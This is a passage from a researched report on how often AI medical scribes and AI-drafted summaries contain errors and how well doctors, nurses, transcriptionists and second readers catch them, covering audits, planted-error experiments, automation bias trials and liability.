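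The five products also failed on different facts. All five got the same fact right only 36% of the time, so a doctor who knows one scribe's weaknesses may have to learn a different set after switching to another.

The most recent and most elaborate audit is by Fox and colleagues at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. Composo therefore has an interest in the subject, but the team tested none of Composo's products and published its method. In June and August 2026, the team ran three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and collected 565 notes. Some consultations were existing recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, some were simulated American visits, and the team wrote the rest.

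An AI model went through every note 12 times, proposed 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two more models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then tried to refute each of these using the note and the transcript, with a third model to break ties. They upheld 618. Many were duplicates, and the team estimates there were about 265 distinct errors.

By this count, 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified error. The figure was 21.3% for the best product and around 40% for the other two, but the team warns against ranking the products because one received text and the others audio. None of them had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name, sex and date of visit. Excluding errors in those details, the overall figure falls to 24.8%.

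The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. Both matter to a UR nurse, since a patient's medicines are often part of the case for a hospital stay. Two of the three products also recorded examinations in ten consultations where the transcript shows that the doctor never examined the patient.

### Why the rates differ

These studies give very different answers, partly because they asked different people to look for different things.

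| Study | Who looked for errors | What they compared the draft with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Treating physicians | Their memory of the visit | 32% of notes had a problem |
| Biro | Medical residents | The visit they had just acted out | 70% of notes had an error |
| Anderson and colleagues | Researchers | A list of key facts | 26.3% of facts were wrong or missing |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models | The full transcript | 31.3% of notes had a verified error |

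Anderson's 26.3% describes a much worse set of notes than Fox's 31.3%, because it is a share of facts, and a note that gets a quarter of its facts wrong contains many errors. Any product looks better when errors are counted per fact or data point than when every note containing an error is counted. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, report that a scribe with a camera got only 2% of 2,160 data points wrong in simulated medication histories, but one of those errors recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

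Fox and colleagues cite a study, by researchers with ties to a vendor, in which doctors found invented information in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If a note has 30 sentences and the inventions fall at random, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. This per-note figure would matter more to a hospital than the per-sentence figure, which a vendor could truthfully advertise.

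Even with the same unit, the result depends on what the reviewer counts as an error. To test this, Fox and colleagues gave 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, to the same AI model with two different instructions. The strict instruction, used for the main audit, was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The lenient one was to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

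| | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors upheld | 9.3% | 79.0% |
| Notes with at least one error | 27.8% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction, with the same notes and model, affected how many notes were found to contain errors. Changing the model had a smaller effect. Under the strict instruction, the OpenAI model found errors in 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as the Anthropic model.

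Other teams have seen the same effect. Fox and colleagues describe one vendor's study in which the share of content flagged as invented fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers accepted reasonable inferences. In another study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

Neither of the Fox figures is the true rate, but there is some evidence that doctors would count more errors than the strict instruction allows. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, judged a sample without knowing which errors the models had upheld. They agreed with 32 of the 33 upheld errors and thought all 13 of the rejected ones were real. Those 13 are a small sample, taken from rejected errors that the models had rated as important, and people asked whether a flagged error is real may be inclined to say yes.

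The strict instruction also explains why omissions look less common in this audit. They made up 23.1% of its errors, compared with 54% to 83% in the Biro and Anderson studies. The models upheld only 6.1% of the possible omissions they checked, against 24.6% of the possible inventions, because showing that a missing fact belonged in a note is much harder than showing that the note contains something nobody said. The models also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a doctor looking in the usual section might not find it. The gap nearly disappears when measured by the share of notes with an omission, which was 15.4% in the Fox audit and 18% at Davis.

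Omissions are probably the most common error in AI scribes' drafts, as they were in every audit where people checked whole notes. The overall error rate is much less certain. The studies also can't show whether scribes are improving, because the 2024 and 2026 audits used different products, visits and standards. Results from outpatient visits are a limited guide to hospital care, where several clinicians may see the patient every day and the notes draw on far more than one conversation.

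### Errors in notes that people write

Doctors' own notes were unreliable long before ambient scribes. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, sent observers to watch nine emergency physicians in training with 180 patients. The physicians believed the study was about how they spent their time. Their notes recorded 1,429 body-system examinations that an observer could have seen, and the observers confirmed 53.2% of them. The notes also listed the body systems in which the physicians had asked about symptoms, and recordings of the visits confirmed only 38.5% of those entries.

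Most of the unsupported examinations were of parts of the body unrelated to the patient's problem. Among patients with abdominal or urinary symptoms, observers found no support for 27 of 33 recorded ear, nose and throat examinations, compared with only 3 of 55 abdominal ones. The likely cause is record software that fills in normal findings automatically. Invented examinations therefore predate AI scribes, but a template usually adds a normal finding, while an AI scribe may add an abnormal one that makes the patient look sicker.

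Doctors also leave a great deal out of their notes. In *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020), actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits to 36 physicians. The notes omitted 455 findings and contained 181 false ones, or about four omissions and nearly two false findings per visit. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024; a different Weiner), researchers filmed 49 real visits at clinics for military veterans. Most of the issues patients raised were missing from the notes, and nearly half of the notes contained something the reviewers couldn't find in the transcript.

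Patients notice some errors in their notes. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed 22,889 people who had read their own notes, and 21.1% reported a mistake. About two in five of those people called it serious. Some described examinations that had never taken place. Half of the patients had read at least four notes, so the rate per note was lower than 21.1%.

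None of these figures can be compared directly with the scribe audits, for the same reason that the scribe audits can't be compared with each other. A fair comparison needs the same reviewers to check both kinds of note from the same visits.

Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration ran the largest comparison of this sort. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five acted visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest in a case of back pain, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. The medical reference service epocrates reports that this recording had background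 noise.

The raters scored each note's overall quality, including its organisation and concision, so the gap doesn't show how many errors there were. The clinicians also had an easier task than usual, because they wrote from a recording with no patient in front of them. The scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency notes in which two raters' scores on its original version were almost unrelated.

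Two smaller comparisons favoured the AI scribes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, raters scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same outpatient appointment, and gave the scribe's notes an average of 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), reviewers preferred the scribe's note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%. Most of that research team worked for Suki AI, which makes the scribe.

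The three comparisons differ on thoroughness, where the scribes did worse in the VHA study and better in the other two. The results on accuracy are more consistent. In the 18 pairs, the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy even though the scribe's scored higher overall. Palm and colleagues reported invented content in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians', a difference that a vendor has no obvious reason to exaggerate. A scribe may well record more of what the patient said than a busy doctor would, but also add more that nobody said.

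The VHA study compared the scribes' raw drafts with clinicians' finished notes. Taylor Anderson, who led the audit of five scribes, points out in The Hospitalist that the study did not examine drafts that a clinician had edited, which are the notes that enter the chart.

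## How many errors one reader catches

A clinician normally edits an AI draft before it enters the chart. How much the edit helps depends on the catch rate, the share of errors in a draft that a checker finds and corrects. Hospitals can't measure this rate in ordinary use because they have no record of the errors that checkers miss. Measuring it requires knowing beforehand where the errors are, and the simplest way to do that is to plant errors in the drafts.

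### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro's team at MedStar Health ran the most direct experiment found so far (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 simulated patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending, and four of the replies contained a serious error.

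Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed reply unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

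In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, physicians caught about a third of the errors on average. This figure is rough because when 7 of 20 people catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 57%, and four errors are a small sample of what can go wrong.

Replies to patients are easier to check than notes and UR summaries in some ways and harder in others. A reply is short and answers a single message, so comparing the two should take less than a minute, and errors should be easier to catch than in a summary of a long chart. But the physicians had never met these patients, and two of the errors were failures of medical judgement. The stomach-bug reply could have matched the parent's message in every detail and still been dangerous. A UR nurse's check depends less on medical judgement and more on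 finding one wrong number among hundreds of pages.

The misspelt drug is the closest of the four to an ordinary transcription error, and at least 13 physicians missed that too.

### Readers with the source in front of them

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set a task much more like a UR nurse's. Three clinicians, all members of the research team, read AI-written summaries next to the source, either a transcript of an outpatient visit or the record of a hospital stay. They highlighted anything important that the summary had left out. In 38 reviews without software assistance, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average and took 11.4 minutes per review. One clinician found 70%, another 63% and the third 20%.

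An AI model identified these omissions by using a human-written summary as its guide to what mattered; none had been planted. The clinicians judged importance differently, and only about 15% of the sentences they highlighted were on the model's list. The gap between the readers may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what belongs in a summary. It is still large, and a hospital with one checker per draft depends on whichever reader is on duty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their scribe audit, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) call the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound.

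Readers are better at catching errors when that is their only task. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to find errors in 200 radiology reports. Half the reports contained a total of 120 errors that radiologists had made in their daily work.

| Readers (two in each group) | All errors found | Omissions found | False alarms |
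|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 75% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 72% | 1% |
| Not radiologists | 66% | 59% | 13% |
| Not physicians | 38% | 20% | 17% |

The radiologists missed about a fifth of the errors, even though the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. Half the reports contained errors, and the researchers had excluded reports whose errors could be confirmed only by looking at the scans again, so the remaining errors were visible in the text.

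Knowing the field clearly helped. The 38% comes from two people who read another profession's reports, one finding 46% and the other 30%, so it isn't an estimate for nurses. But it suggests that a hospital would catch far fewer errors if someone without clinical training did the check.

No published experiment found so far has counted how many planted errors a nurse catches in scribe notes, UR summaries or queries. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg wrote in *From authoring to editing* (October 2026) that no study had measured whether doctors in training catch the errors in the AI-drafted notes they sign. They want medical schools to plant errors in notes from simulated visits to teach and measure this skill.

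*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes six physicians who wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That is a much better result than in the MedStar experiment, but the test was unplanned and rests on one fairly conspicuous error.

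### Bad advice about a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians could resist a model's wrong recommendations. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations were sound for half the physicians, but for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors into those for three of the six cases.

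About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If those averages cover all six cases, the gaps were probably about twice as large in the three cases with flawed advice.

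The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice that one group never received. A physician working alone might also have scored 73%.

The trial also tested diagnosis, not proofreading. A proofreader can check the chart to see whether a breathing rate of 23 is correct. These physicians had to work out what was wrong with a patient from a description, and graders scored the possible diagnoses they considered, the evidence they cited for and against, and the tests they would order next. Someone can be good at one task and poor at the other, so the trial provides little evidence about the catch rate for a visit note or a UR summary.

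This finding is more relevant to queries. A doctor who opens a query suggesting "sepsis due to urinary infection" has to decide whether she agrees with the diagnosis, using evidence that somebody else selected. Physicians recently trained in the weaknesses of AI were still misled in a similar position.

### Why readers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the clearest measurement of this bias, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

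The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience gave only partial protection, as the most experienced group fell from 82% to 45.5%. The radiologists could see the images throughout, and an unaided reader would presumably rate far more than 20% correctly.

People rely on a machine partly according to how reliable they think it is, so telling them how reliable it is can help. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in three of them. The group that also saw the model's general accuracy score and a traffic light showing how far to trust it on each case scored 7.6 points higher on reasoning.

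Vigilance falls over many good drafts, whereas automation bias can affect the first one a person reads. Biro's team suspected that vigilance had fallen in their study, since 14 of the 18 replies contained no planted error and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts. But they didn't vary the number of flawed replies, so this explanation is a reasonable guess. Bala (2026) makes the same argument about the Davis pilot. At the pilot's rate of serious errors, a doctor with 20 visits a day would see about one seriously flawed draft among the 20.

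If vigilance does fall as drafts improve, better software may not lead to better notes. Suppose an AI scribe makes 10 errors in every 100 notes and doctors catch 60% of them, so four get through. A new version makes only five errors, but the doctors check less carefully and catch only 20%, so four still get through.

Time pressure is easier to quantify. The unaided clinicians in Bedi's study spent 8.4 seconds per sentence of source text, including editing. The longest records in the study, sets of notes from hospital stays, averaged about 358 sentences, so one record would take 50 minutes at that pace. A CDI specialist with the usual six to ten new charts a day would need between five and more than eight hours for the new charts alone. If she were as accurate as Bedi's readers, she would still miss half the omissions.

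A draft saves more time when the reader corrects less of it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. A busy doctor who discovers this can go back to writing replies or edit the drafts less. None of these experiments gave some readers more time than others, so the effect of extra time on the catch rate is unknown.

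Many writers blame fluent text for missed errors. The Hospitalist quotes Maxim Topaz as saying that AI fills gaps with "plausible-sounding language" that can mask omissions. Raka and colleagues add that writing a note forces a doctor to weigh and order the facts, while reading a polished one encourages quick acceptance. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly. Fluency also can't fully explain the missed errors, because a typo makes text less fluent and most of the MedStar physicians missed the one in the drug's name.

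The evidence is surprisingly mixed on whether omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. Fox and colleagues point out that the MedStar physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each, and the radiologists in Zhou's study found omissions nearly as often as other errors. Only the non-physician readers did much worse on omissions, finding 20% of them.

A likely explanation is that experts know what a report should contain. A radiologist expects a chest report to mention certain structures and can notice when one is missing. But a reader couldn't know from expertise alone that a particular patient had mentioned an aspirin allergy. Most of the omissions in these tests were expected items or conclusions that the draft failed to draw, so the tests probably overstate how well readers find missing facts.

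Some omissions also matter less than one would think from the counts. In the emergency department study, the auditors found six items missing from the AI drafts. The six physicians had left out the same item 58% of the time in the notes they wrote by hand for the same cases.

### The doctor who was in the room

People usually reply that the treating physician is a better checker than any of these readers because she was there, and for some errors that must be right. In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, the draft for a telephone consultation about a rash included a false physical examination. The clinician would know at once that it was false, whereas a UR nurse reading the draft later might have no reason to doubt it.

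However, being in the room with the patient is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The emergency physicians in Berdahl's study were in the room too, and still recorded many examinations that the observers never saw. They knew what they had done but didn't compare the note with it.

The advantage also fades, most obviously with time. The Davis physicians had probably forgotten some details within hours, and a doctor who answers a CDI query two days later remembers much less. No study found so far has compared doctors' catch rates after five minutes, four hours and two days. The experiment would be fairly easy to run with recordings to check the doctors' answers against.

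In a hospital, "the treating physician" may be several people. One doctor admits the patient at night, another takes over in the morning, and a third signs the discharge summary, which covers days she wasn't on duty. She remembers her own part of the stay, but for the rest she is in the same position as any other reader.

Even a fresh memory is of little use for checking some facts. Few doctors can recall a patient's exact creatinine or the time of the last intravenous dose. A nurse with the chart open will check those more reliably than a doctor relying on memory. All six physicians in the emergency department study wrote up the same cases, so most of them can't have treated the patient whose draft mentioned a nonexistent splint, but five still removed the error.

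The treating physician is therefore the best person to check what the patient said and what she herself did, provided she reads the draft soon afterwards. Later readers are least able to check these facts.

### Edits are not catches

Hospitals often judge whether doctors check AI drafts by the edit rate, which is the share of drafts or of words that doctors change. Software records this rate automatically, but a high rate does not prove that doctors checked carefully.

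In the MedStar experiment, between 55% and 65% of the physicians edited each flawed reply, but no more than 35% fixed the error in it. For each of the four errors, at least four physicians edited the reply but left the error in place, perhaps softening the tone or adding a greeting. A dashboard that counts edits would have classed these physicians as attentive reviewers.

The edit rate can even rank people in the wrong order. In an invented example, two doctors each receive 100 drafts containing 40 errors.

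| | Drafts edited | Errors corrected | Edit rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A, who dislikes the scribe's style | 80 | 10 | 80% | 25% |
| Doctor B, who changes only what is wrong | 25 | 28 | 25% | 70% |

The number of errors in the original drafts is unknown. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of how hospitals evaluate generative AI, gives the median edit in Taylor's pilot alongside the errors the physicians reported. Neither figure shows how many errors remained when the physicians signed the notes.

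Readers who notice more errors may not correct more of them. Bedi and colleagues also tested software that highlighted likely omissions for the reader. Together, the software and the clinicians identified 79% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians alone. But when an AI model compared the edited summaries with the sources, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points both with and without the software.

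Doctors' own safety ratings have a similar limitation. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 hospital discharges in which physicians used the AI's text in 57% of their final notes and gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. That feedback is useful for learning which errors doctors notice, but it can't include the errors they miss.

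### What a signature means for liability

A clinician who signs a note generally adopts everything in it as her own statement, whoever or whatever wrote the draft. Saying that the scribe made something up explains how the error arose, but it is a weak defence.

An error in a signed note usually counts as malpractice under American state law only if the injured patient can show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard, and caused the injury by doing so. If a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor signs the note, and a colleague who relies on it prescribes penicillin, the doctor who signed may be liable for a severe reaction even though she didn't prescribe the drug. If the pharmacist spots the allergy in an older record and stops the order, the note is still wrong, but the patient has no injury to sue over.

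The doctor's lawyer might cite the MedStar experiment to argue that most physicians would have missed the omission too. Whether this argument succeeds would depend partly on the state. Some courts judge a doctor mainly by what competent colleagues customarily do, which favours the argument. Others ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, and under that test even a common lapse can be negligent.

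Evidence of how a doctor checked a draft may matter as much as the legal standard. Record systems commonly log when a user opens and signs a note. A doctor who signed a two-page draft four seconds after opening it, or left its blanks unfilled, would struggle to persuade a jury that she had read it. A surviving recording could show exactly what the patient said about the allergy and so support whichever side was right.

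UR nurses face less of this risk, because a wrong summary usually leads to a payment dispute. It could still harm a patient if, for example, a missing finding led to a denial and the patient went home too early.

The hospital may share the liability. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and patients can also sue a hospital over its own conduct, such as giving staff a tool it knew was unreliable and no time to check the output. If a hospital had found that its doctors caught one in three errors and still relied on their signatures alone, it would have to explain that decision.

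## Whether a second human check catches what the first missed

Hospitals have long had two people check dictated notes. Speech recognition software turns the doctor's recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrects the text, and the doctor reads and signs the result. The most direct measurement found so far of what a second check adds comes from this process, and it predates the use of language models to write notes.

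### From the recording to the signature

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes through these steps. (A different Zhou team tested readers of Chinese radiology reports.) The notes were 83 office notes, 75 discharge summaries and 59 operation reports, dictated in 2016 by 144 doctors at two hospital groups, in Boston and Colorado.

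To count errors, the researchers had a pharmacy or medical student replay each doctor's recording at different speeds and write a reference transcript. Annotators then compared that transcript with the software's text, the transcriptionist's version and the signed note. Two practising physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning that they could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care, even indirectly through a billing error. In one example, the software turned "the patient disagreed with this recommendation" into "the patient did agree".

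| | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with any error | 209 | 129 | 92 |
| Notes with a significant error | 138 | 32 | 17 |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors, and the doctors then removed 133 of the remaining 461 (29%). The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the doctors did better on these than on errors overall, removing 20 of the remaining 41 (49%). With so few significant errors left, the doctors' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

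The doctors' check reduced the number of notes with a significant error from 32 to 17, a drop of about 7 in every 100 notes. Those 17 went into the record with an error that two people had missed. In one case, a doctor dictated a dose of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

### What the doctors corrected

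The doctors' results varied widely by type of note.

| Note type | Errors before the doctor's check | Errors after | Share removed | Significant errors before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office notes | 128 | 53 | 59% | 17 and 9 |
| Discharge summaries | 195 | 163 | 16% | 13 and 6 |
| Operative notes | 138 | 112 | 19% | 11 and 6 |

(The paper also gives a figure of 239 for office notes before the doctor's check, but only 128 fits its total of 461.)

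Doctors removed about half of the significant errors from all three types of note. They seem to read office notes much more carefully than hospital notes, but nearly all of the difference is in minor errors, of which they removed 60% from office notes and 15% from the other two types combined. Fixing a wrong drug and ignoring a wrong preposition is a reasonable use of a doctor's time, so the 16% for discharge summaries is less alarming than it seems. The hospital may matter as much as the type of note. All the office notes came from the Boston group, and signed notes from one of the two groups had about three times as many errors per word as those from the other.

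The doctors were much better at correcting some kinds of error than others. The rows in this table overlap because the researchers classified each error by both its form and its subject.

| Kind of error | Before the doctor's check | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 31 | 12 | 61% |
| Drug names and doses | 15 | 6 | 60% |
| Missing words | 174 | 133 | 24% |
| Numbers | 12 | 10 | 17% |
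| Diagnoses | 21 | 18 | 14% |
| Physical examination | 15 | 15 | 0% |

A reader can notice nonsense without the recording, but a sentence with a word missing may still make sense. The doctors were presumably relying on memory, which was often not fresh, since half of the notes waited more than 23 hours between the transcriptionist's edit and the doctor's signature, and one waited 146 days. Doctors may be better at catching drug errors because they can compare the note with the patient's medication list, although the study did not test this. Most of these counts are small, so only the difference between nonsense and missing words is reasonably firm.

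Some doctors may have signed their notes without reading them. When a transcriptionist could not make out a word, she left a marked blank for the doctor to fill. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes (7.4%) still contained these blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A blank is about the easiest error to notice, since the transcriptionist has already marked it. A doctor who could not remember the word could still have rewritten the sentence. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many notes had blanks when they reached the doctors, so we can't calculate what share the doctors caught.

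Many doctors clearly opened their notes, because they changed the style of 71, added information to 59 and deleted information from 37. As in the MedStar experiment, a doctor can edit a draft and still leave its errors in.

### What the comparison leaves open

The transcriptionists' 94% and the doctors' 29% don't show which group is better at checking, because the two groups were given different errors. The transcriptionists received about 38 errors per note, many of them obvious, while the doctors received about two per note, all of which a trained person had just missed or failed to resolve. The transcriptionists always went first, so nobody knows how many of the 8,161 errors the doctors would have removed if they had gone first, or how many the transcriptionists would then have found.

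The two groups also had different skills and sources. Transcriptionists edit text for a living and listen to the recording, while doctors know the patient and what they meant to dictate. Two checks by doctors, or two by transcriptionists, might have produced quite different results.

The error counts also include any new errors made during review. If a doctor corrected three errors and typed a new one, the total fell by only two, so the doctors corrected at least 133 errors. They got no credit for correcting their own slips of the tongue, because the researchers judged each note against what the doctor had said. The transcriptionists may have had a small advantage, since the students used the transcriptionists' versions as a guide when writing the reference transcripts.

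In a second, smaller test, the study's two annotators marked up the same 33 documents. They found 329 errors between them, but only 171 were on both lists. On average, each annotator found 250 errors, or 76% of the combined total, and the other added 79. Both were trained, had the reference transcript in front of them and had no other task. Most of the 158 errors that only one of them found were trivial, but 32 concerned clinical information. The researchers did not require both annotators to cover the other documents, so the study's error counts are probably too low at every stage.

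Applying these results to AI drafts requires some guesswork. About 84% of the errors in the software's text were in ordinary English words, and some of its phrases were gibberish. A language model writes fluent sentences, so it makes few of the nonsense errors that doctors caught best. It also often leaves things out, and the doctors restored few missing words. A doctor's second check of an AI draft might therefore remove less than 29% of the remaining errors.

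*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, still cites the study as evidence that human review works, in a passage on clinicians' editing and approval. It reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, which are the shares of notes with such an error before and after both checks. The number of these notes fell by 121, from 138 to 17, but the transcriptionists' check accounted for 106 of that drop and the doctors' check for only 15.

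An ambient scribe usually sends its draft straight to the doctor, without a transcriptionist editing it first. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2018 that moving all the editing from transcriptionists to clinicians could increase errors if clinicians lacked the time to review their notes properly. A hospital that makes this change loses the transcriptionist's check, which removed 94% of the errors in the study, and relies on the doctor's check, which removed 29% of those that remained. The doctor's check would presumably remove a larger share if it came first, but the study doesn't show how much larger.

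### AI-drafted hospital summaries at NYU Langone

The nearest equivalent with a language model is a study from NYU Langone Health in New York. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that drafts the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay.

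The study used 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days from December 2023. For each stay, the patient's own clinicians had written one hospital course, and the tool drafted another using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in training) edited both versions without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read a patient's chart and three minutes to improve each version.

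Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions in pairs. They also had ten minutes with the chart and did not know who or what had written each version. Two attendings judged each pair, giving 200 comparisons.

The attendings judged the clinicians' version freer of invented or erroneous content in 52 comparisons and the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, they rated the clinicians' version only slightly better. In later discussions, they attributed many of the AI version's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. They found the AI version more complete, and the overall scores were about equal.

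The attendings therefore saw a difference in accuracy in 71 of 200 comparisons, even though a resident with access to the chart had already edited both versions. This suggests that a second reader can notice errors that the first left in. But the attendings rated the summaries and did not correct them, and a rating of "no difference" could mean that both versions were accurate or equally flawed. Nobody counted the errors before the residents edited the summaries, so it is impossible to calculate a catch rate for either group.

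The attendings also often disagreed with each other. Two attendings gave a pair the same score only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality they were rating, although their scores were usually within one point on a five-point scale. The benefit to a hospital of adding a second reader would depend on which attending it was.

The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the clinicians' versions. Small and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI drafts were better to begin with. That may be true of their completeness, but the attendings found more errors in the AI versions, so the residents may have trusted the AI drafts too readily. In *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review), William Small warns that AI can convince clinicians that what it shows them is correct.

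The paper describes its result as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. That evidence is thin, because the AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. The residents could then have removed the same share of errors from both versions and still left more in the AI one. The paper also lists the software, its instructions and the study design as possible causes alongside automation bias.

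The conditions were also harder than on a real ward in one respect. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), a commentary on the study, points out that the residents did not know the patients and may not have had time to detect subtle errors. The same applies to the attendings. The NYU residents had three minutes per summary, for stays that averaged almost six days, whereas *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each scribe draft.

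The software is now out of date. Its models could not process a whole hospital record, so it worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. After the study, NYU Langone and Epic added a link from each fact in a draft to the note it came from, which should make checking faster for every reader. NYU Langone also planned a randomised trial that would give the tool to only some clinicians and compare the two groups' note quality and time spent on notes, but the trial would not measure what a second reader adds.

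A more recent pilot at Stanford used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 attending physicians worked with its summaries for ten weeks. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors. If errors are that rare, a second reader has fewer to catch, and a study would need many more summaries to measure the benefit of a second check.

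### Second readers of radiology reports

Radiology departments have much more experience with second readers. In many, a junior doctor drafts the report on a scan and a senior doctor reviews it before it becomes final. People write these drafts, usually by dictation, but the senior doctor is in a similar position to anyone checking text that a colleague has already reviewed.

Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, tracked the changes senior radiologists made to 78,625 reports at University Hospital Basel. The radiologists added or deleted an average of 4.1 words per report. The words they changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none". In German, "one" and "none" are *eine* and *keine*, which differ by a single letter and are easily confused by speech recognition. Getting any of these four words wrong can reverse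 the meaning of a finding.

The amount of editing varied between specialties, from about one and a half words per report in breast imaging to about nine in brain imaging. Some of this difference reflects the type of scan, since senior radiologists hardly changed reports on plain X-rays. Format also mattered, as they changed an average of 0.2 words in the findings section in specialties that used structured templates and 2.0 in those that used free prose. But the software counted every change of wording, including those made for taste or opinion, and could not count the errors that the senior radiologists missed.

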